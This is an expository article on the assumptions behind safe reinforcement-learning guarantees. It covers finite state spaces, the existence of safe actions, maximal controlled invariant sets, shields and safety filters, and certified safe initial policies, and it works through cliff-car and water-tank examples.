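# Assumptions behind safe reinforcement-learning guarantees: finite spaces, existence of safe actions, and a certified safe initial policy

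## What a safety guarantee in reinforcement learning promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what follows and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a rule that the agent must follow while it collects reward. For some methods, researchers have proved that the agent will follow the rule, in some cases even while it is still learning.

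A robot vacuum cleaner on the upper floor of a house, with an open staircase at the end of the landing, is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts. The states are the situations the vacuum can be in, described by its tile, direction and battery charge. The actions are to drive forward, turn left or turn right. The transition probabilities, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, give the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. For example, driving forward on carpet moves the vacuum one tile, but on polished wood it slides two tiles one time in twenty. The reward is one point for every dirty tile it cleans. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This property fails if the floor is sometimes wet and the state does not record it, because the same action in the same state can then have different transition probabilities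 on different days.

A policy is a rule for acting: $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. One cleaning round, from leaving the dock to returning, is an episode, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The agent does not know the transition probabilities when it starts, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Some of these actions may be unsafe. For example, the most direct way to learn what driving forward does at the top of the stairs is to drive forward, which could make the agent fall.

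One remedy is to include safety in the reward, for example by subtracting 100 points for a fall. The vacuum then learns to avoid stairs by falling down them, and the designer has to guess how large the penalty should be. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) point out that no simple relation links the weight on safety to the probability of staying safe, and that a heavy weight can produce a policy that stays safe by not doing the task. Much of the field therefore uses the reward only for the task and treats safety as a separate constraint.

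### Three different promises

Researchers use "safe" for at least three constraints, and a reader who mixes them up can badly overestimate a theorem.

The strictest guarantee is that the agent has zero probability of entering an unsafe state at any time during the episode. Since the vacuum slides two tiles on wood one time in twenty, under this guarantee it is not allowed to drive forward when the stairs begin two tiles ahead.

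A weaker promise allows a small probability $p$:

$$\Pr_\pi\left[s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t\right] \le p.$$

Paternain and colleagues define safety over the whole trajectory. Their limit applies to the probability of being in an unsafe state "for some $t$", which is stricter than a limit at each time step. If a policy has a 1 percent chance of being in an unsafe state at each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of at least one unsafe state over 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent. Under their theorem, a policy meets a whole-run limit of 5 percent if its average per-step probability is no more than 0.05/100, or one in two thousand.

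The third promise concerns totals. Each step carries a cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$ alongside its reward, and the policy must keep the expected total cost of an episode within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d.$$

An MDP with such a budget is called a constrained MDP. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) attribute the popularity of this formulation to the total cost having the same mathematical form as the total reward, which lets much the same algorithms handle both.

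An inequality in the same survey connects the expected-cost budget to the chance limit. If every step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0, the probability of ever being unsafe is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. A budget of 0.01 therefore guarantees a chance of at most 1 percent, and a budget of zero means the agent never enters an unsafe state. A budget of 25 guarantees nothing about this probability, since no probability exceeds 1. The inequality also requires an undiscounted sum. Many algorithms multiply later costs by a discount factor, so an unsafe step late in the episode adds very little to the total.

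### What an average can hide

Suppose a robot vacuum incurs a cost of 1,000 for falling down the stairs and no cost for anything else, and its expected cost per round must not exceed 25. If it falls once in every fifty rounds, its expected cost is 20, so it satisfies the constraint, but running once a day it will fall about seven times a year. *SteinGate* (2026) notes in its setup that an expected-cost limit lets a policy balance rare catastrophic failures against many safe runs.

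Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give a similar example in which 90 episodes have zero cost and 10 have a cost of 100 each, so the mean is 10, well under the budget of 25. They then ran trained policies for 100 episodes each in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, and averaged the cost of the ten worst episodes. On one navigation task, the algorithm Constrained Policy Optimization had a mean cost of 19, within the budget of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Across five algorithms and three navigation tasks, the mean cost of the worst tenth was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

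Those multiples need careful interpretation, because most of the policies behind them also exceeded the budget on average. The exception, Constrained Policy Optimization, hardly performed the task, with a reward of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms. The gap between mean and tail is also avoidable. On tasks where a simulated body must run without exceeding a speed limit, Tetteh and Fleming brought the worst episodes within budget with little loss of reward, although an expected-cost theorem would not have required this.

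### When the promise applies

A guarantee may cover only the final policy, or every policy the agent runs during training. Wachi and colleagues sort existing algorithms by this distinction, and many of the best-known constrained-MDP methods aim at safety only after convergence. That may be good enough for an agent that trains in a simulator, where falls do no damage, or for offline learning, where the agent trains on a fixed set of old data and never acts in the real environment. A robot that learns on the real landing also needs to be safe during training. For that case, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, tolerate poor reward during learning but require safety in every episode.

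Between these two lies a family of results that limit the total violation added up over all episodes of learning. Here the small print matters. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, separate two ways of adding. Written for costs, with $\pi_k$ the policy in episode $k$ and $K$ episodes in all, they are

$$\text{soft} = \max\left\{0, \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(J_c(\pi_k) - d\right)\right\}, \qquad \text{hard} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\left\{0, J_c(\pi_k) - d\right\}.$$

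In the soft sum, an episode with expected cost below the budget offsets one above it. For example, if the budget is 25 and the expected cost alternates between 0 and 50, then after 1,000 episodes the soft violation is zero, while the hard violation, which counts only the amounts over budget, is 12,500.

A good bound on the hard sum can still allow harm. Such bounds typically grow like $\sqrt{K}$, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero while the total can keep rising. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound of that order for the policies their algorithm returns. When they also count the exploratory actions the agent takes, the rate for soft violation worsens to $K^{3/4}$. At $K = 10{,}000$ episodes, ignoring constants, the two rates give 100 and 1,000. They state that their guarantees do not imply safety in each episode.

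The strongest results of this type promise zero violation in every episode, but that promise can apply only to the expected cost over a random choice of policy. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm chooses at random at the start of each episode between a policy already known to be safe and a newly learned candidate. Suppose the budget is 25, the known policy costs 5 on average, and the candidate might cost as much as 45. The algorithm then picks each with probability one half, so the expected cost is at most 25. But in about half of those episodes the agent follows the candidate, which may be over budget on its own.

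### The form of the theorems and the meaning of δ

Nearly all of these results have the same logical form. The safety theorem of Li and colleagues is typical. It assumes that a strictly safe policy exists, meaning one whose expected cost is below the budget by some margin, and that the learner knows this policy and its costs. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every policy the algorithm runs and the policy it finally returns satisfy the constraints. They prove it for finite sets of states and actions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a statement of the same form for continuous states, with probability $1 - 2\delta$.

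The chance limit $p$ applies to how often a fixed policy ends up somewhere unsafe, while $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails during learning because a limited sample misled the agent about costs and transitions. If $\delta$ is 0.05 and a hundred vacuums learn separately, the theorem of Li and colleagues allows about five of them to run an over-budget policy at some point in training, and it doesn't limit how far they exceed the budget.

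Usually $\delta$ covers the whole of training, which makes the guarantee hard to meet. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, describe $\delta$ as a "probability budget" and say that every step beyond the known safe region uses part of it. Their theorem stays within the budget by using safety margins that widen as measurements accumulate. In their experiment, which simulated a rover on terrain data from Mars, they used a constant margin instead, and so aimed at safety per measurement rather than over the whole run. The rover explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move, but the theorem does not cover this run.

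If an assumption is false, the theorem does not apply, and its conclusion may hold or fail. The theorem then gives no lower bound on the probability of safety, not even one smaller than $1 - \delta$. The value of $\delta$ does not account for the chance that the assumptions are false. Engineers who are 90 percent confident in their assumptions and choose $\delta = 0.01$ can claim about 89 percent confidence in safety from the theorem ($0.9 \times 0.99$). Reducing $\delta$ to 0.001 raises this to just under 90 percent, and no further reduction can raise it above 90 percent.

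Sometimes the doubtful condition lies inside the learning system. The formal guarantee in *ProSh* (2025), a method that blocks actions it rates as too risky, depends on the accuracy of its learned risk estimate. For engineering reasons, the model used in practice can also differ from the one in the proof. Vignola and colleagues prove their theorem for a Gaussian process, a statistical model of the environment, but use an ensemble of neural networks to drive a real remote-controlled race car. The car kept within its cost limit throughout learning, but the evidence for its safety comes from the experiment because the proof covers a different model.

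### The assumptions

These theorems rely mainly on five assumptions. The state and action sets are finite, so an algorithm can count how often it has tried each action in each state. The designer knows something about the environment before the agent first acts, such as which transitions are possible or how far a simulator can be from reality. Every state the agent can reach offers a safe action, meaning one after which the agent can still avoid unsafe states indefinitely, whatever random transitions occur. The designer has an initial policy that meets the safety requirement before any learning takes place. Where the requirement is a limit on expected cost, that policy stays below the limit by some margin.

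## When a safe action exists

An agent can be in a safe state and still have no way to avoid an unsafe one later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before any sensor could register a fall.

The car is $d$ cells from the edge, where $d$ runs from 0 (the last cell before the drop) to 5. Its speed $v$ runs from 0 to 3, and it cannot reverse. At each step the driver lowers the speed by one, keeps it or raises it by one, and the car then moves forward by its new speed. For example, a car at distance 5 and speed 2 that keeps its speed ends the step at distance 3. This gives 24 states $(d, v)$ on solid ground, plus one unsafe state for a car that has gone over the edge.

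At $(2,3)$ the car is still on the road. Braking takes it to the last cell at speed 2, and braking again lowers its speed to 1, which still takes it over the edge. No other sequence of actions keeps it on the road. At $(0,0)$ the car is on the last cell and can stay there forever by keeping its speed at zero, but it can't return to where it started. Being safe now, being able to stay safe forever, and being able to return are therefore three separate properties. The car at $(0,0)$ has the first two, and the car at $(2,3)$ has only the first.

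Even when some policy could keep the car safe, a particular policy may not. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) trained five algorithms to brake for an obstacle, with continuous distance and speed, and tested each from the same 15 starting states. Their own method and Constrained Policy Optimization stopped in time from all 15, while the other three algorithms each failed from at least one. A safe stop was therefore possible from every starting state, and the failures were due to the learned policies.

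### The maximal controlled invariant set

A set of safe states is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, the agent has an action after which it is certain to be still in the set. The twelve car states with speed 0 or 1 form such a set, because a car at speed 1 can always brake to a standstill on the spot. The union of two controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant, since in each state the agent can use whichever action works for the set that the state came from. Merging all of them therefore gives one largest set, the maximal controlled invariant set, written $\Omega^*$. In a finite MDP, the safe actions in a state $s$ of $\Omega^*$ are

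$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a : P(s' \mid s, a) = 0 \text{ for every } s' \notin \Omega^*\}.$$

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition in a form that also covers continuous states. Its extended version (2025) gives a short proof that no policy can stay safe with probability 1 from a state outside $\Omega^*$. If a policy did, it could never leave the set of all states from which it stays safe with probability 1. That set would be controlled invariant, and adding it to $\Omega^*$ would give a controlled invariant set larger than the largest one, which is a contradiction. The policies that never fail from any start in $\Omega^*$ are therefore exactly those that use only safe actions there.

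If the MDP is finite and someone knows which transitions are possible, a backward algorithm computes $\Omega^*$. It starts with all the safe states and deletes every state in which each action has some chance of leading outside the current set. It then does the same with the smaller set, until a round deletes nothing:

$$\Omega_0 = S \setminus S_{\text{unsafe}}, \qquad \Omega_{k+1} = \{s \in \Omega_k : \text{some action leads only to states in } \Omega_k\}.$$

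Every state in the final set has an action that keeps the agent in that set, so the set is controlled invariant. It is also the largest controlled invariant set of safe states, because the algorithm starts with every safe state and never deletes a member of such a set. Each member always has an action that keeps the agent among the remaining states.

Braking is always the car's safest action, so the algorithm deletes a state in the first round if even braking takes the car over the edge. A braking car moves $v - 1$ cells. The first round deletes $(0,2)$, where braking moves the car one cell, and $(0,3)$ and $(1,3)$, where it moves the car two. $(2,3)$ survives this round because braking leads to $(0,2)$, which is not over the edge. In the second round, $(0,2)$ is no longer in the set and keeping the speed at 3 takes the car over the edge, so the algorithm deletes $(2,3)$. The third round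 deletes nothing. From $(3,3)$, for example, braking leads to $(1,2)$, then to $(0,1)$, and then to a stop at $(0,0)$.

A car that brakes at every step moves $v-1$ cells, then $v-2$, and so on down to zero, for a total of $v(v-1)/2$ cells. It can stop only if $d \ge v(v-1)/2$, so it needs one cell at speed 2 and three cells at speed 3. Four states fail this test, the same four that the algorithm deletes. The table lists the safe new speeds for each of the other 20 states.

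| | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| v = 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| v = 2 | deleted, round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| v = 3 | deleted, round 1 | deleted, round 1 | deleted, round 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

On a road this short, choosing speed 3 is never safe, although a car that starts at speed 3 with at least three cells to spare can still stop.

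The table also shows why looking one step ahead isn't enough. Suppose a safety check blocks an action only if the car would go over the edge in that same step. At $(5,2)$ it lets the car accelerate, which leads to $(2,3)$. There it blocks everything except braking, which leads to $(0,2)$, where it has to block every action. Accelerating at $(5,2)$, two steps earlier, had already made going over the edge unavoidable.

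Whether a safe action exists depends only on which transition probabilities are zero. Suppose the brakes fail one time in a million, independently at each step, and a failure leaves the speed unchanged. From $(5,1)$, a driver who keeps braking goes over only after six failures in a row, which has probability $10^{-36}$. The backward algorithm still deletes $(5,1)$ and every other state in which the car is moving. The six states with speed 0 remain, and the only safe action in each is to stay parked. A less strict requirement would limit the probability of going over instead of requiring it to be zero.

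### A shield for a water tank

A shield applies the same calculation to a learning agent. In the notation of *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield assigns a set of allowed actions to each state and changes the agent's choice only if it lies outside that set. This notation allows the set to be empty, so whether the agent always has an allowed action depends on how the designer builds the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always allows at least one action.

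The running example is a hot-water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. Its users draw between 0 and 1 litre per second. The inlet valve adds between 1 and 2 litres per second when open and nothing when closed. The agent has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the designer knows the safety rule from the start. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds after each switch, to limit wear.

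Alshiekh and colleagues first write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The part about wear becomes a formula meaning that, at every step, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it is also closed at the two steps after that. A standard translation turns the formulas into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves to an error state as soon as the agent breaks the rule. A second automaton, the abstraction, describes which water levels can follow one another when the valve is open and when it is closed. It contains no probabilities and no information about energy.

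Combining the two automata gives a two-player game with 602 states. In each round the environment picks any water-level reading that the abstraction allows, and the system then opens or closes the valve. The system wins if the play never reaches the error state. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can avoid the error forever, whatever the environment does. It is therefore the game's maximal controlled invariant set, and backward deletion finds it. Most of the states are winning, and in each of these the shield allows exactly the valve settings that lead to another winning state.

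The shield enforces two thresholds that are not written in the rule. It does not let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, and when the water runs low it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds and may add 2 litres per second, so opening it at 93 can bring the level to 99, and opening it at 94 can bring it to 100, which breaks the rule. Once closed, it must stay closed for three seconds while users may draw 1 litre per second, so closing it at 4 leaves at least 1 litre, and closing it at 3 may leave none.

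The shield never runs out of actions if the tank starts in the winning region. In a winning state, whatever level comes next, at least one action leads to a winning state, because otherwise the environment could force the error and the state would not be winning. The shield allows that action. The next state is then winning too, so the same reasoning applies again.

It also needs the tank to behave as the abstraction describes. If a reading contradicts the abstraction, the game moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call the paradise state, where the system has won by definition and every action is allowed. A tank with a faulty inlet that delivers 3 litres per second could therefore lose its protection.

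The shield also blocks no more actions than necessary. For each action it blocks, Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment, consistent with the abstraction and all observations so far, in which taking that action creates a nonzero probability of later breaking the rule, whatever the agent does afterwards. A designer who wants a more permissive shield therefore needs a more precise abstraction.

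### How the worst case can empty the set

The tank example works only because the largest possible outflow, 1 litre per second, does not exceed the smallest inflow through an open valve, which is also 1 litre per second.

If users could draw 1.1 litres per second, an open valve might still supply only 1, and the level could then fall by 0.1 litres in a second. Even a nearly full tank could run dry after about a quarter of an hour of continuous bad luck. With levels measured in tenths of a litre, the first round of the backward algorithm deletes the level of 0.1 litres, because one bad second there empties the tank. The second round deletes 0.2 litres, since one bad second leads to 0.1, and so on upwards. After at most 999 rounds no level is left, so the game has no winning state and the shield has no action to allow at any level.

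In practice such a tank might never run dry. With an average draw of half a litre and an average inflow of one and a half litres, a long run of worst-case seconds is extremely unlikely, but the game allows it. A difference of a tenth of a litre, which could be just measurement error in a flow meter, determines whether there is a shield that hardly ever interferes or no shield at all.

### What the agent learns behind a shield

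Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the agent, where it gives the agent a list of safe actions, or after the agent, where it replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. In both arrangements the agent and the shield together face an ordinary MDP, so a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges here. In the second arrangement, the rule for picking the replacement must stay fixed, or the environment the agent sees would keep changing.

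They tested this in several simulations, and computing a shield took two seconds or less wherever they report a time. A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, agents reached an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In the underwater game *Seaquest*, the shield didn't improve the score, but the shielded agent kept both safety rules.

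The reward also depends on which safe action replaces a blocked one. In a grid world with a moving opponent, Alshiekh and colleagues had the agent rank its preferred actions and let the shield take the first safe one. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the best path. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, note that common shields pick the replacement at random or use a fixed fallback, ignoring the consequences of each safe action. Their shield simulates the safe options a few steps ahead, and in their grid worlds even a short look ahead could be enough to find the optimal path.

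A good reward is weak evidence that an unshielded agent is safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents on a slippery cliff path beside lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. The shielded agents earned a high reward early on and fell in only a few times. Their shields use thresholds on the probability of ever reaching the lava, so an occasional fall is consistent with the guarantee.

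### Safety filters and the price of safety

Oh and colleagues distinguish shields, which are built from a finite model, from safety filters, which do the same job directly on the original system, often with continuous states. They prove that a "perfect" filter need not reduce reward in the long run, although many researchers expect both shields and filters to do so because they restrict the agent's options. A perfect filter $\phi$ takes a state in $\Omega^*$ and a proposed action and always returns a safe action, leaving the proposed action unchanged if it is already safe.

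The theorem has four standing assumptions:

1. The states and actions form spaces on which probabilities are well defined, which need not be finite, and $\Omega^*$ is closed and not empty.
2. Every training episode starts inside $\Omega^*$.
3. The transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
4. A perfect filter exists, and it does not change over time either.

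Under these conditions the agent never leaves $\Omega^*$ during training, whatever learning algorithm it uses. An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs also converges with the filter in place, as long as its usual requirements, such as enough exploration, still hold. If the learned policy's reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible with the filter, then the policy and filter together achieve a reward within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best policy that never fails.

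The optimal values are the same whether the agent learns through the filter or chooses directly among the safe actions. At $(5,2)$, for example, the cliff car can propose braking, keeping its speed or accelerating. The filter passes the first two and replaces the third with one of them, so an agent that tries all three compares only the results of braking and keeping its speed. A driver who knows the safe actions chooses between the same two options. The same holds in every state, so the optimal values in both problems satisfy the same equation, which has only one solution.

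This holds only if the filter uses the maximal set. A filter built on the twelve states with speed 0 or 1 is just as safe, because that set is also controlled invariant. But if the car has to deliver a parcel to the last cell, starting from a standstill at distance 5, it needs five steps under the restricted filter, however long it trains. With the perfect filter it can get there in four, at speeds 1, 2, 1 and 1.

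Every state in $\Omega^*$ has a safe action by definition, so the fourth assumption is really that someone can build the filter, which requires knowing $\Omega^*$ exactly. The requirements on the environment itself are that $\Omega^*$ is nonempty and that the agent starts inside it.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a simulated car. In the first, the car drives to a goal between fixed pillars, and its observations have 72 dimensions. In the second, it circles quickly inside a square wall, and its observations have 40. Exact methods for computing $\Omega^*$ stop being practical at about six continuous dimensions, so they trained a neural network to act as an emergency driver and built two filters around it. One filter relies on a learned estimate of whether a state is safe. The other simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of emergency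 driving, and allows the action only if the car stops within that time.

Training with the simulating filter produced no violations on either task across five random seeds, over 100,000 training steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. The filter that used the learned estimate allowed some violations, but fewer than Constrained Policy Optimization or soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm whose only safety mechanism here was ending an episode at the first violation. With either filter, the final reward matched or exceeded that of both comparison methods. The simulating filter also sped up learning on the circle task, probably because the task rewards high speed near a wall and the filter prevented many crashes.

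The zero count is convincing as a test of the filter, but it covers only the training of the task policy. The emergency driver had already trained for two million simulator steps, 13 to 20 times as long. The simulating filter is also imperfect, because it rejects any action from which this particular emergency driver cannot stop, even if a better one could. The theorem's reward guarantee therefore does not apply to it, and the good rewards are an experimental finding. The filter is provably safe because the walls and pillars in these tasks never move, so a stopped car stays safe forever. In traffic, another car can hit a parked one, so the designer would have to find a different state in which to wait.

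### Papers that assume a safe action

Many papers skip the computation and assume the result. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) defines the safe states as those that meet all the safety specifications. It then assumes that from every safe state some sequence of actions keeps the agent among the safe states, and concludes that every safe state has at least one safe action. For the cliff car, this assumption is false if "safe" means on solid ground, because four of the 24 states violate it. It is true if "safe" means belonging to the 20 states that remain after the backward algorithm, but those states must first be computed.

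Walter and colleagues acknowledge this. They discuss one way to obtain the safe states, which is to compute a controlled invariant set beforehand, allowing for bounded disturbances. They also point out that methods that enclose all possible next states tend to enclose too much, and that their assumption holds only if the enclosure is tight. In the cliff car example, if the enclosure allows for one cell of forward drift per step, even for a parked car, the worst case carries every car over the edge and no safe action remains in any state.

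Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *SAFER*, use a weaker notion of a safe action, which only has to avoid a violation at the current step. Their method learns from recorded robot trials, labelled safe or unsafe, to turn abstract commands into movements, so that commands near zero produce the movements most likely to be safe. To prove that some range of commands around zero produces only safe movements, they assume that safe actions always exist and that the learned model is optimal. But a car that takes only safe actions in this sense can accelerate at $(5,2)$, brake at $(2,3)$ and reach $(0,2)$, where no safe action exists.

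Their experiments do not test the proposition directly. They chose the range from data so that it would contain at most 15 percent unsafe actions. During 50,000 training steps on each of six grasping tasks, the robot arm touched the container between 7 and 1,707 times, depending on the task. Their method had the fewest contacts of the five they compared on every task.

### Being able to return

The car parked at the edge of the cliff stays safe but learns nothing new, which is a serious limitation for an agent that has to explore. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety with this limitation in mind. An MDP is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy, so that it can eventually undo every mistake. Most exploration algorithms of the time relied on ergodicity for their guarantees, but physical systems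 rarely have it because some mistakes, such as crashing a helicopter, are irreversible.

Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy safe at level $\delta$, say 0.98, if an agent that follows it until a randomly timed recall can then return to its home state with probability at least $\delta$. Their $\delta$ is a required probability of success, whereas the $\delta$ in the learning theorems above is a probability of failure. Their criterion is stricter than permanent safety in that it rules out dead ends that are harmless in themselves, but looser in that it allows an agent to break a speed limit if it can still get home. Their framework can also limit the probability of leaving a given safe set.

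They also show that, under this criterion, a list of safe states or safe actions is not enough to define safety. Suppose each crossing has a one in ten chance of stranding a rover. The probability that the rover can still get home is 81 percent after two crossings and 73 percent after three. If the required probability is 0.8, the same action in the same place is acceptable twice but not a third time, so only whole policies can be safe or unsafe. The result for $\Omega^*$ can still work state by state because it allows no probability of failure, so repeating a permitted action adds no risk.

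In another of their examples, a way home certainly exists, but the agent does not know which one to take. The agent believes it is in one of two worlds, with equal probability, and the way home leads through a different state in each. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that works well enough across all the worlds the agent considers possible.

Averaging the possible worlds into one model doesn't solve the problem either. If a gate is equally likely to be always open or always locked, then in the averaged model it opens with probability one half on each try. An agent that plans with this model expects to get through if it keeps trying, even when the gate is always locked.

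Deciding whether any policy meets Moldovan and Abbeel's criterion is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. They therefore use a stricter condition that is quick to check. They plan with the average transition probabilities but subtract a penalty for each uncertain step, and they prove that the resulting estimate never exceeds the true probability of getting home. Because the condition is stricter, it can reject policies that meet the original criterion. In their grid world, where the agent can always step down but can climb only one level at a time, the penalty for an uncertain move was twice as large as it needed to be.

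That grid world also shows that a move can be safe before the agent can know it is. The safe explorer first rejected a move because it saw no way back, then made it after uncovering more of the map. An ordinary explorer moved greedily and got stuck. On randomly generated maps, the safe explorer uncovered more ground than ordinary explorers did, because the latter's efficiency guarantees assume they can always get out again.

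The larger experiment simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on real terrain data from Mars, covering 2 by 1 kilometres in 20-metre squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. Moldovan and Abbeel measured exploration by how much the rover reduced uncertainty about the terrain heights. It scored 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90, and 35,975 at 0.70. Without a safety constraint it scored 3,214, because it soon got stuck in a crater. A constraint of 0.98 that used only the average transition probabilities did as badly as no constraint.

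A safety level of 1.0 was impossible on this terrain. The model describes each unknown height by a bell curve, which always leaves some probability of a slope too steep to climb, so no route home across ground the rover hasn't measured exactly is guaranteed to be passable.

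## What happens where no safe action exists

Outside the maximal controlled invariant set, every action leaves some chance that the agent will later enter an unsafe state. Theorems that assume a safe action exists do not apply there. Agents do end up outside the set, so a designer has to decide in advance how the agent should behave there.

### How an agent loses its safe actions

An agent can start in a state with no safe action, like the cliff car at speed 3 with two cells of road left. Such states are easy to miss in recorded data. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, describe robot trials in which someone stops the robot just before a collision. The last recorded state counts as safe, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. They removed all unsafe samples from the data for 17 simulated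 tasks and trained six existing methods on the rest. No method met the cost limit on more than three tasks. They then simulated accidents with a learned model of the environment and added these to the data. This raised the number of tasks on which the method FISOR met the limit from 0 to 15, but lowered its average normalized reward from 0.50 to 0.14.

A disturbance larger than the designer assumed can also remove the safe actions, as happened with the water tank when its users could draw 1.1 litres per second instead of 1. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem with a humanoid robot that has to keep every part of its body out of an area where a person might stand. After a light push the robot can regain its balance and stay clear, but a strong enough push can make entering the area unavoidable.

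Safety rules can also contradict each other. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) tests shields on a standard example, a pump in a mine. If the water is high, the pump must run at the next step to prevent flooding. If there is methane, the pump must be off at the next step to prevent an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the controller breaks a rule whether it turns the pump on or off.

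### Brakes that fail one time in ten

Randomness alone can leave only the parked states safe with probability 1, as in the example of the cliff car with imperfect brakes. The risk in the other states depends on how often the brakes fail. Suppose they now fail 10 percent of the time. At speed 1 and distance $d$, the driver's best option is to brake at every step. The car then goes over only if the brakes fail $d+1$ times in a row, which has probability $0.1^{d+1}$. That is one in ten on the last cell and one in a million at distance 5.

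The risk at higher speeds can be calculated from the states already solved. At $(3,3)$, braking succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes the car to $(1,2)$, where the lowest risk is 0.19. Braking fails with probability 0.1 and takes the car to $(0,3)$, where going over is certain. The total risk is $0.9 \times 0.19 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.271$. The table gives the lowest probability of ever going over from each state.

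| | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v = 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| v = 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.109 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| v = 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.271 | 0.198 | 0.118 |

If the designer accepts a 5 percent chance of going over during the whole run, some policy meets the requirement from 14 of the 24 states, none of them at speed 3.

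### Noise without an upper limit

The parked car is still safe because nothing moves it. If random disturbances act on the agent at every step and have no maximum size, even that refuge disappears. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study an agent that controls one number, such as the temperature of a room. The position changes according to

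$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the agent's action and $w_t$ is random noise. They point out that if the noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve and so has no upper limit, no action keeps the position inside a fixed interval with probability 1, even when the agent knows $a$ and $b$ exactly.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 and the position must stay between $-5$ and $5$. The agent's best policy is to aim for zero at every step. Its chance of leaving the interval is then about one in 1.7 million per step, 44 percent over a million steps, and 99.7 percent over ten million. With a wider interval, the agent would take longer on average to leave, but it would still eventually do so.

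Schiffer and Janson therefore allow a total probability $\delta_{\text{traj}}$ of leaving the interval during a run of $T$ steps. The agent can meet this limit by dividing it evenly among the steps and the two boundaries, and keeping its expected next position far enough from both. With $\delta_{\text{traj}} = 0.05$, the agent in the example has to aim within 1.52 of zero for a run of 100 steps and within 0.44 for a run of 10,000. For a million steps, it has to aim at least 5.45 from each boundary. No point in the interval is that far from both, so this method leaves no permitted action. The interval has to widen as the run gets longer for the requirement to remain feasible.

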